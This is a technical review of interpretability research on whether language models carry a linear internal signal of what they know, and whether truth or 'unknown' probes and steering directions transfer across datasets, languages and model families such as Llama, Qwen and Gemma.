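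The scores also measure whether an answer is true to a given passage, which differs from knowing a fact. One example pairs the question of which star of the film *Now You See Me* was born in Oman with a passage that gives Isla Fisher's birthplace as Oman. A model that had never encountered Fisher's name could check the answer against the passage. When Choi and colleagues amplified the high-scoring heads in a Llama 2 chat model and asked it TruthfulQA questions without a passage, its truthfulness hardly changed (56.4% before, and 56.9% or 55.4% after, depending on which model the scores came from). The heads involved in checking an answer against a passage may not be the ones that matter for recalling facts.

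### A rotation fitted on neutral sentences

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran a better test of the family view. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. For each pair, they ran 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models and fitted a rotation between the activations 60% of the way through each network. Where the widths differed, they used the closest equivalent of a rotation. The alignment used no labels, and its sentences were separate from the questions they later used to test the probes.

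The simplest probe also transferred best. For TruthfulQA, this probe was the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Across the first 12 pairs, its AUROC on the receiving model was 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the same kind of probe trained on that model. It therefore kept 86% of that probe's above-chance AUROC, or 74% of that of a stronger probe trained on the receiving model.

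Model family made little visible difference. The median share kept was 85.6% across the first 12 pairs, four of which were within a family, and 86.6% across the other 18, which were all between families. These medians could hide a modest advantage for the four related pairs, but the results for individual models also give the family view little support. With probes from other families only, the share kept was lowest for Qwen3-4B (78%) and highest for Qwen3.5-9B (94%), two models from the same developer. The family averages were all between 85% and 88%.

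Some differences between models remained after alignment. Alpman and Altun compared the transferred direction with the receiving model's own, correcting for sampling noise and for whatever the 600 sentences did not capture. On TruthfulQA, the corrected cosine was about 0.37 for the first 12 pairs and 0.35 for the other 18, where 1 would mean identical directions. Averaging the probes from several other families raised the median AUROC from 0.808 to 0.821 and improved results on all six models. This would make sense if each model's direction combined a common component with its own deviation, since averaging partly cancels the deviations.

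The main limitation is that the label again records whether an answer is true, not whether the receiving model knows it. A probe that separated hard mathematics problems from easy ones kept even more of its above-chance AUROC after transfer, about 95%, as expected under the shared-questions view. The transferred and native directions had a cosine of only about 0.13, so successful transfer does not imply that two models use nearly the same direction.

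### Why a closer fit transferred worse

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps. These matched the two models' activations more closely on neutral sentences but carried the truth probe less well:

| Map fitted on 600 sentences | Cosine on held-out sentences | TruthfulQA AUROC, all 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.806 |
| Rotation after whitening | 0.68 | 0.753 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.738 |
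| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.694 |

A simple case shows what goes wrong with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Suppose two models' coordinates match exactly along some direction, and the squares of those coordinates add up to $S$ over all the sentences. With penalty $\lambda$, ridge regression multiplies that coordinate by

$$\frac{S}{S+\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $S = 100$ keeps 91% of its size, but one with $S = 1$ keeps only 9%. This shrinkage barely worsens the overall fit, because the weak direction contributes little to it, but a probe that depends on that direction performs much worse. A rotation leaves both directions at full size.

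Neutral sentences differ mainly in things like topic and wording, so they may vary little along a truth direction. In a larger run with 20,000 sentences, the strongest quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variance, but 19.6% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight lay outside them. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of directions to about 12% of their size, but the strongest quarter only to 88%.

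The results also depended on the choice of layer and sentences. The share kept in the first 12 pairs fell from 86% at 60% depth to 59% at 50% depth, so testing only the earlier layer would have produced much more support for the family view. Replacing the neutral sentences with unlabelled questions and answers in the TruthfulQA format raised the AUROC across all pairs from 0.806 to 0.857, partly because the new examples followed the same template as the test.

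### Small models and linear maps

In 2026 a researcher working alone posted an experiment on an online forum. The experiment is often closer to what people mean when they say model families differ. It compared Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 passages of general text.

The comparison used debiased CKA, which leaves out each passage's similarity to itself. This removes the similarity that wide models show by chance, which would otherwise be about 0.17 for random activations of width 2,048.

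| Models compared | Highest debiased CKA | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs from different families | 0.18–0.22 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The similarity between families was weak but real, since none of 500 random shufflings of the passages matched it. However, the Llama pair is a poor example of independent training, because Meta made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the pruned models to imitate larger Llama models. They also share a tokenizer, and their highest score came from the first layer, where the network has done little processing.

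Scores between families are higher with other inputs and models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports linear CKA above 0.5 for many pairs of instruction-tuned models on general instructions and trivia questions. A low average on web text therefore doesn't establish how similar two families are, let alone how similar their knowledge signals are.

The forum experiment also used linear maps, fitted on the general text, to transfer probes between models, though none of the probes' labels concerned what a model knows. From Llama 1B to Llama 3B, a probe for sports articles reached 97% accuracy and one for toxic text reached 74%. From Gemma 2B to Qwen 1.5B, the sports and toxicity probes reached 71% and 64%, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment did no better than guessing.

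The map probably caused part of the failure between Gemma and Qwen. When the researcher refitted it on the news articles used for the sports probe, accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, although this should have made the task easier. A full map between these models has about 3.5 million weights, which makes overfitting likely. The researcher ran this test on only one pair of families. By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe using relative representations had an average AUROC of 0.93 across three families, although the structure of the prompts accounts for some of that success.

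### Correctness probes on new questions

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for differences between families by testing a probe trained on one dataset on another dataset within the same model. If a model's "known" direction changes with the questions, it has no single direction for another model to share.

The probes read the last token of each question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Kazei trained them on one of three sets of factual questions and tested them on the other two. Each probe was scored by the margin between its accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of this margin on new datasets, where it fell from 18.9 points to 15.2. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B were −14% and −54%, so on average their probes did worse on new datasets than always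 guessing the more common outcome.

Llama also had a much stronger signal. On PopQA, its probe beat the best predictor based on the question alone by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen model has more parameters than the Llama model, so size doesn't explain the gap. Refusals don't explain it either, because Llama's probe still beat the question-based predictor by 20.8 points after Kazei removed the questions Llama declined to answer.

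Kazei suspects that the difference comes from a stage in Llama 3's later training that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If Kazei is right, any developer could adopt the training method responsible. Applying it to a Qwen model would test this explanation.

Qwen's probe had almost no margin to lose, so its figure of −14% of that margin means little. Gemma's negative figure reflects two sharp drops on PopQA, which might come from a shift in all the probe's scores that would not affect AUROC.

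A larger Llama model doesn't fit the pattern of a single, portable Llama signal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for correctness on different kinds of task were nearly perpendicular, with cosines no larger than 0.10. In Qwen, the overlap between the directions for science questions and TruthfulQA was near zero at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.17 at 7 billion. These results don't directly conflict with Kazei's, because the tasks differ, but they make it hard to attribute portability to model family alone.

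The clearest difference between families is in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which measures how much of the truth signal a probe loses if it can use only one direction. Among three small models that recalled 32% to 36% of the facts tested, the loss was 0.062 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.098 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.141 for Llama 3.2 1B. A difference in how many directions carry the signal is relevant evidence for the family view, because no rotation could remove it. However, the loss was only 0.007 in the chat version of the same Gemma model, so chat training changed Gemma's loss by more than the largest gap between the three families. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also finds that later training rearranges truth directions, by separating sycophancy (agreeing with the user) from other kinds of untruth.

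### When a failed transfer means little

A weaker argument against convergence is that any disagreement between models' directions shows a difference in geometry. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, found a direction for empathy in each of three models, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. On 12 new texts, scores from Phi-3's probe correlated with human ratings at 0.71, compared with −0.06 for the Qwen model and 0.18 for the Llama-based model. Cadile concludes that each architecture implements empathy in its own way, but notes that transferring a direction between models would require aligning their representations.

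Each probe in this test used its own model's activations, so mismatched coordinates can't explain the low correlations. They would affect a direct comparison of the models' directions, since unaligned directions should disagree, and these three models have different widths, which rules out comparing their directions number by number. The small sample might explain the low correlations. With 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68, which overlaps widely with the interval for Phi-3.

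A weak signal in the receiving model can also look like a difference between families. No transferred probe could do well on Qwen3-1.7B if the model's activations barely predict its errors. Small model size could also contribute, because the capacity hypothesis predicts that small models will have less similar representations than large ones. The forum experiment and Kazei's both used models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, whereas Alpman and Altun found that truth probes transferred well among models with 4 to 12 billion.

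The mathematics failure on GPT-OSS-20B is harder to dismiss because neither small size nor a weak signal explains it. But GPT-OSS-20B was the only model from its family in the test, so the cause could be something other than its family.

A direct test would compare how well probes transfer within and between families, using at least two separately pretrained models from each. Fine-tuned copies of one model would not count because they share the original's geometry. The models should answer similar numbers of questions correctly, and the labels should record whether the model receiving the probe can recall the answer. If lineage determines the arrangement, probes should keep a clearly larger share of their above-chance AUROC within families than between them. Alpman and Altun's Qwen and Gemma pairs would be a good starting point if each model's own successes and failures replaced the TruthfulQA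 labels.

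## Whether a single model has one signal of what it knows or several

The convergent-representation hypothesis in its usual form requires each model to have one signal of what it knows that holds across topics. But each model might use a different direction for each subject, so a probe trained on trivia could work on both Llama and Qwen and still fail on chemistry or arithmetic in either model. Two models could share all of these directions, but showing this would require separate evidence for each subject, and the angles between the directions would also have to match.

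Researchers can test whether a single model has one signal of what it knows or several by training a probe on one set of questions and running it on another. The model's activations for both sets share the same coordinates, so poor alignment between coordinate systems can't explain why a probe fails on the second set.

### A direction learned from trivia

The best evidence for a single signal comes from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). They gave questions to six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. They then computed a direction by taking the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtracting the average for those it got wrong.

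The researchers trained this direction on trivia alone and tested it on other questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier that had only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The ranges cover the six models:

| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia direction | AUROC from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
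| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the direction on trivia but generally transferred less well to other subjects. The direction therefore seems to depend less on features specific to trivia questions.

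Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions scored lowest, below even the ones the models answered incorrectly, so the direction seems to measure something like confidence. In Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A high score may mean that the model has stored a lot about a person, even if it gets the date wrong.

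Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning, and suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. Their results on simple sums don't fit that distinction. A model can probably answer "What is 5 plus 2?" from memory, whereas a word problem takes several steps. The distinction may therefore be between recalling an answer and working one out. Even at the best layer for GSM8K, the trivia direction's AUROC was at most 0.678. A direction trained on GSM8K classified 65–67% of cases correctly, apparently with right and wrong answers weighted equally. The activations therefore contain some information about success on word problems, but the trivia direction misses most of it.

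### What a mean shift is

Subtracting one average from another works well if knowing the answer moves every activation by about the same amount in the same direction. This pattern is called a mean shift. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers:

| Topic | Unknown | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Film | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Song | (5, 0) | (5, 2) |

The unknown questions average (3, 1) and the known ones average (3, 3), so the shift is (0, 2). A probe that scores each question by its second number orders eight of the nine pairs correctly and ties on the other, because the known song and the unknown film both score 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Adding a quarter of the first number to the score separates the groups completely, with every known question at 3.25 or more and every unknown one at 2.75 or less. A full probe can therefore beat the difference between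 averages by canceling some of the variation that comes from the topic.

A signal this simple would make transfer between models easy. If a rotation $R$ maps one model's activations onto another's, it also maps the first model's averages onto the second's, and the shift $\delta$ becomes $R\delta$. The alignment then has to match only one vector, rather than one for each topic, as it would if the shift differed by topic.

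*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the researchers used probes to tell the two apart from the models' activations. They first reduced the activations to the few dimensions most related to the label. In nine models, they compared a trained probe with a rule that labels each answer by whether its activations are closer to the average for true answers or for false ones. The AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other. In GPT-2, 25 labeled answers were enough for this rule to reach 90% of the AUROC it achieved with all the data.

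Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran similar tests on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, again using answers supplied by the datasets. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the results were:

| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.952 |
| Only the direction between the two averages | 0.834 |
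| Everything except that direction | 0.499 |

The single direction supplies about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over guessing.

### Why removing one direction proves little

The fall to 0.499 looks like proof that the model has only one signal, but it would happen however many signals the model had. Suppose a logistic-regression probe starts with all its weights at zero and a constant that matches the share of positive cases. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is then

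$$n_1(\mu - \mu_1),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of positive cases, $\mu_1$ is their average activation and $\mu$ is the average over all cases. Removing the direction between the two class averages makes them equal, so the gradient is zero. The loss has no other low points, so the best probe gives every case the same score.

For example, suppose known athletes shift by (2, 0) and known songs by (0, 2), with equal numbers of each. The average shift is (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves athletes with a shift of (1, −1) and songs with (−1, 1). Each topic still has a clear signal, but the two cancel out in the average, and a probe trained on both topics detects no signal.

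Cho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In five of their models, erasing the direction reduced AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, but they didn't use this result to count dimensions. Instead, they swapped a small part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect answer and checked whether the predicted label changed. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions, depending on the model.

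They also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. Adding it to the activations of Qwen2-7B while the model answered TruthfulQA questions lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Across six models, the error rates with the direction added and subtracted differed by 2.8 to 10 percentage points. The direction evidently somewhat influences answers to these questions, but the results don't show that it would influence answers to others.

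### One model in several languages

If a model's signal of what it knows doesn't depend on a particular set of questions, it should still appear when the questions are translated. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. Their probes separated true statements from false ones, questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, and sound questions from those with a false premise, such as a question asking when Google released ChatGPT.

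In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English to detect false premises was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best. Xiao and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost between languages by adding the difference between the two languages' average activations to every activation in the target language. A full linear map recovered nearly all of it. The first result is more convincing, because a full map fitted on translated questions can pass on information about their labels, as it can between model families. Adding the same vector to every activation can't change how a probe ranks the questions. It only corrects the probe's threshold, so the probe must already have been ranking many questions correctly in the new language.

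The labels in this study are the same for every model, since whether an entity exists doesn't depend on what a model has learned. In a 2026 experiment closer to self-knowledge, researchers trained a linear probe in one language to predict whether a multilingual model's answers would be correct. The probe also worked in other languages, but how well depended on their similarity to the training language. As in the study by Xiao and colleagues, the useful layers were in the middle of the network. The same layers process all the languages, so neither experiment shows that separate models converge. But both suggest that the signal depends little on the words used to ask the question.

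### Different datasets, different directions

Other experiments suggest that a single model has several signals. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other datasets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a set of real and made-up answers, the TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. Lee and colleagues found that the shifts for different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

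*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers would be correct, using 16 datasets that covered facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to each other, and a probe trained on one dataset usually did little better than guessing on another. They conclude that a model learns several kinds of uncertainty.

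Nearly perpendicular directions can still have something in common. Suppose the direction for each dataset is the sum of a common part $c$ and a deviation of its own, and that the deviations are unrelated to one another and all have length $d$. The cosine between any two datasets' directions is then

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + d^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.12$, a single dataset's direction has a cosine of 0.35 with the common part. Averaging the directions from three datasets raises this to 0.54, and averaging ten raises it to 0.76, because the deviations partly cancel. Errors in estimating each direction from limited data also make the measured cosine smaller than the true one.

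Cho and colleagues found an improvement of this kind. When they trained one probe on three datasets and tested it on another, its average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions). These scores would be hard to explain if the datasets had no signal in common. The smaller GPT-2 models reached only 0.50 to 0.56.

The transfer results in Cohen and colleagues are also hard to interpret because they are accuracies, which depend on a threshold. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report both accuracy and AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on questions about cities, but an accuracy of 0.500 with a threshold chosen on trivia. The direction ranked the questions well, but all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. The same shift may explain some of the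 apparent failures among the 16 datasets.

Even by this strict measure, Cohen and colleagues found good transfer among some factual datasets and among sets of math word problems. Transfer between datasets was also better in instruction-tuned models. If later training partly merges separate signals, the argument from text prediction explains less of why the signal is unified in chat models. But the trivia direction already worked on questions about people, cities and sums in what was apparently the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

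### Different tasks and different kinds of ignorance

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) looked for "hallucination neurons", individual neurons that predict a model's errors. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers that rely on a small subset of neurons and tested each in six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in the others. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

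But the domains differed in task as well as subject. The general questions asked for facts, while the other datasets required the model to identify legal holdings, answer science questions, classify the tone of financial news, make moral judgments or find vulnerabilities in code. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both need logical reasoning, but both datasets were also multiple-choice, which could also explain it.

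Some transfers fell far below 0.5. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments. This could happen if the classifier had learned which answer the model was about to give. A model that too often calls code vulnerable makes most of its errors when it says "yes", but on another task it might make most of them when it says "no".

The neurons a classifier selects are also a poor guide to whether two domains share a mechanism. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the old and new sets of neurons overlapped by less than half on average. Strengthening or switching off the selected neurons changed error rates by less than one percentage point.

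A question can also be unanswerable for reasons unrelated to the model's memory. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared three such cases in six models: mathematical problems that omit a necessary quantity, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. They used two datasets for each case. Probes transferred well between the two mathematical datasets (AUROC 0.77–0.97) and between the two passage datasets (0.77–0.90).

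Probes for questions that nobody can answer transferred poorly to mathematics. One scored about 0.995 on its own dataset but only 0.46–0.57 on a set of mathematical problems. However, a simple classifier based on word frequencies also separated that probe's training questions well, at 0.94, so the probe may have learned how such questions are phrased. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, transfer to mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They consider it unresolved whether there is a separate signal for questions that nobody can answer.

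They also tested whether probes trained on single questions could detect when a user had supplied enough information over several turns of conversation. At the middle and late layers, where the probes normally worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on three of the four models. A monitor that detects one reason for not answering may therefore miss another.

### Recalling something is not the same as being right

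Even within factual recall, a probe may detect something narrower than its label suggests. For example, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago. This association may help it answer some questions about him correctly, but it can also lead the model to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the internal states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B distinguish such errors from correct answers.

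They gave each model 12,293 factual prompts. To measure how much an answer depended on the name in the prompt, they blocked attention from the name to later tokens and checked how much the model's predictions changed. They labeled a wrong answer "associated" if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. An example of an unassociated error is guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of a person the model knows nothing about. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

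The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers:

| What the detector used | Llama, unassociated errors | Llama, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the activation at the last token. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states mainly reflect whether recall took place, not whether the answer is true. The labels exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than a typical correct answer does. But the detectors did poorly even when trained specifically on associated errors, so a different threshold wouldn't help.

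Training a model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it would make an unassociated error and to answer those it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that would have led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that would have led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly. It therefore treated questions leading to associated errors almost the same as those it could answer. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that would have led to them. Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed group on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least-viewed.

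The term "self-knowledge" therefore overstates what these probes detect. The signal indicates that a name has triggered a strong stored association, which may not answer the question. This also fits the case in which Claude recognized an author and then made up a paper's title.

The results in *The Confidence Manifold* appear to conflict with this, but they come from models reading complete answers written by other people. Its probes separated true answers from common misconceptions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, even though many misconceptions presumably rest on strong associations. When Lee and colleagues applied a direction learned from supplied answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, and the directions for the two kinds of answer were almost perpendicular. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that a model may have different signals for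 false statements in a text and for its own failures of recall.

### The signal most likely to converge

The signal that different models most plausibly share appears before the model answers and indicates that the subject of a factual question has triggered recall. It appears across several factual topics, and a similar signal appears across languages. It is also consistent with the known-entity features in the middle layers, which respond to athletes, films, cities and songs. One direction may not capture the whole signal, but different factual datasets seem to have enough in common for a probe trained on one to work on others.

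The case for a general signal that an answer will be correct is much weaker. Multi-step reasoning, missing information and the truth of a finished statement may each have a separate direction, and models might converge on some of these but not others. The transfer of mathematics probes between model families is therefore weak evidence about whether models share a recall signal. The FacLens experiments are more relevant because FacLens predicts failures of factual recall from the question alone.

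The recall signal is easy to confuse with the fame of a question's subject, since Wikipedia page views detected Llama's unassociated errors nearly as well as the model's activations did. Telling the two apart still requires questions that one model can answer and another can't.

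## Whether models use the signal, and whether it steers other models

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose a model's middle layers mark LeBron James as known, but the later layers do not use the mark. A probe would still score well, although the mark would not influence whether the model answers or declines. The argument from text prediction depends on the signal having an effect, because the signal is supposed to regulate the model's confidence.

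### Two tests of use

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which adds a multiple of it to the activations, or by ablation, which removes it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the two operations are

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v .$$

With $v = (0, 1)$, for example, ablation turns (3, 4) into (3, 0).

Steering tests whether a direction can change behavior, and ablation tests whether normal behavior depends on it. A strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, so steering needs a random direction for comparison. Ablation can miss a signal the model uses if the model has the same information elsewhere or the experimenter measures the wrong behavior. Usama and Chang's ablation, for example, changed few answers to reasoning problems, but a signal of recall is more likely to affect whether a model declines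 to answer, as the unknown feature did in Gemma.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for 25 low-confidence questions from that for 25 high-confidence ones, all of which the model had answered correctly. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest along this direction toward low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence. About half of the additional answers were right.

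The direction clearly affects abstention, but it may not be purely a measure of knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, so the direction may partly push the model toward or away from that option. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers. But the model picks whichever option is most probable, so this shift is nearly the same as the decision they want to explain. Their GPT-4o results avoid this problem. The model's confidence when it had no option to abstain predicted its later abstentions much better than question difficulty did, though this is only a correlation.

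The effect of steering can also depend on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models that process text and video. Steering Qwen3-VL-8B toward uncertainty raised abstention on control questions from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt, but from 11% to 54% under a guided one. In Gemma, the standard prompt only partly suppressed the effect. So if steering fails under one prompt, the model may still use the direction under another.

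### Unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway

A 2026 experiment posted on an online forum found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did not abstain on most unanswerable questions, even though a linear probe could identify them from the model's internal activations. The experiment used 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset, about 1,000 of which have no definite answer because they are, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each group), but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

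The post concludes that Llama represents answerability well but often fails to act on it. The gap looks even larger in the published counts, which show that Llama also abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions. Its abstentions were therefore almost unrelated to whether a question was answerable.

However, this doesn't show that Llama doesn't use its knowledge signal. Models differ in which answerable questions they can answer. If Llama declined an answerable trivia question because it didn't know the answer, it used the signal properly, but the experiment would count this as an unnecessary refusal. Discussing a hypothetical question isn't necessarily a mistake either. The probe may also have detected differences in style, since the answerable questions came from existing trivia datasets and the dataset's creators assembled the others separately. The experiment included no steering or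 ablation, so it can't show whether the direction affects Llama's behavior.

### Why the strongest claim needs two families

Even if Llama and Qwen both use a knowledge signal, they may not use the same one. Each could have its own direction that makes it decline to answer, unrelated to the other model's. Steering each model with its own direction would work whether or not the models share a signal.

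If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, a direction learned from Llama and transferred to Qwen without any knowledge labels should make Qwen decline to answer more often, and should work about as well as Qwen's own direction.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* comes closest to testing this. Sadeghi and Becker studied chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They looked for directions for three properties: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether a factual question is "unknown", meaning that none of the model's six attempts to answer it was correct.

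### The best direction for reading and for steering

Within each model, Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu .$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$. Smaller values of $\lambda$ give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group.

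The earlier example with athletes, films and songs shows why reading the signal and steering with it might need different directions. Knowing the answer changed only the second number of an activation, but the best probe also added a quarter of the first number to cancel differences between topics. Steering along that probe's weights would therefore change the topic as well as the knowledge signal.

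To compare directions fairly, the researchers scaled each one to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probe was in all three models. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. Gemma's $\Delta\mu$ still steered the model, although it barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60). For "unknown", the best directions for detecting and steering were closer, and the probe had 73% to 100% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$.

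### Carrying "unknown" to another model

Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels. Converting a probe from one model to another requires a different rule from converting a steering direction. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with the first number of every activation doubled. Adding (1, 1) to A's activation then corresponds to adding (2, 1) to B's. But a probe with weights (1, 1) on A needs weights (0.5, 1) on B to give the same scores. In general, a steering direction $\delta$ becomes $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$, and a probe $w$ becomes $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same result.

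For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, and carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own. The difference was larger for "unknown". The researchers measured steering by how much it raised abstention on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again:

| Source and target | Share of above-chance AUROC the carried probe kept | Rise in abstention, carried direction (points) | Rise, target's own direction | Rise, random direction |
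|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 92% | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 |
| Llama to Gemma | 92% | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Qwen to Llama | 89% | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 91% | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Gemma to Llama | 95% | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 96% | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 |

The carried directions had 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Pushing in any direction would have produced some of this effect, because uncertain answers change easily. Subtracting the effect of the random direction lowers the range to roughly 15% to 70%. From Llama to Qwen, the carried direction had barely more effect than the random one, even though the carried probe worked very well.

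This is the most direct evidence that a knowledge-related direction from one family can change behavior in another. But most of the "unknown" cases were abstentions, and the prompt included an example that answered a question about an invented person with "I don't know". The models may therefore share a representation of being about to give this reply, rather than a signal that recall has failed.

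The maps may also account for some of the lost steering effect. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts for truthfulness and sentiment. For those two properties, a rotation transferred probes about as well as the linear maps in 10 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker did not use a rotation for steering, so how well it would transfer the "unknown" direction remains open.

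Even a model's own "unknown" direction mainly affected its uncertain errors, raising abstention on them by 18 to 44 points. Abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that some wrong answers look like successful recall inside the model.

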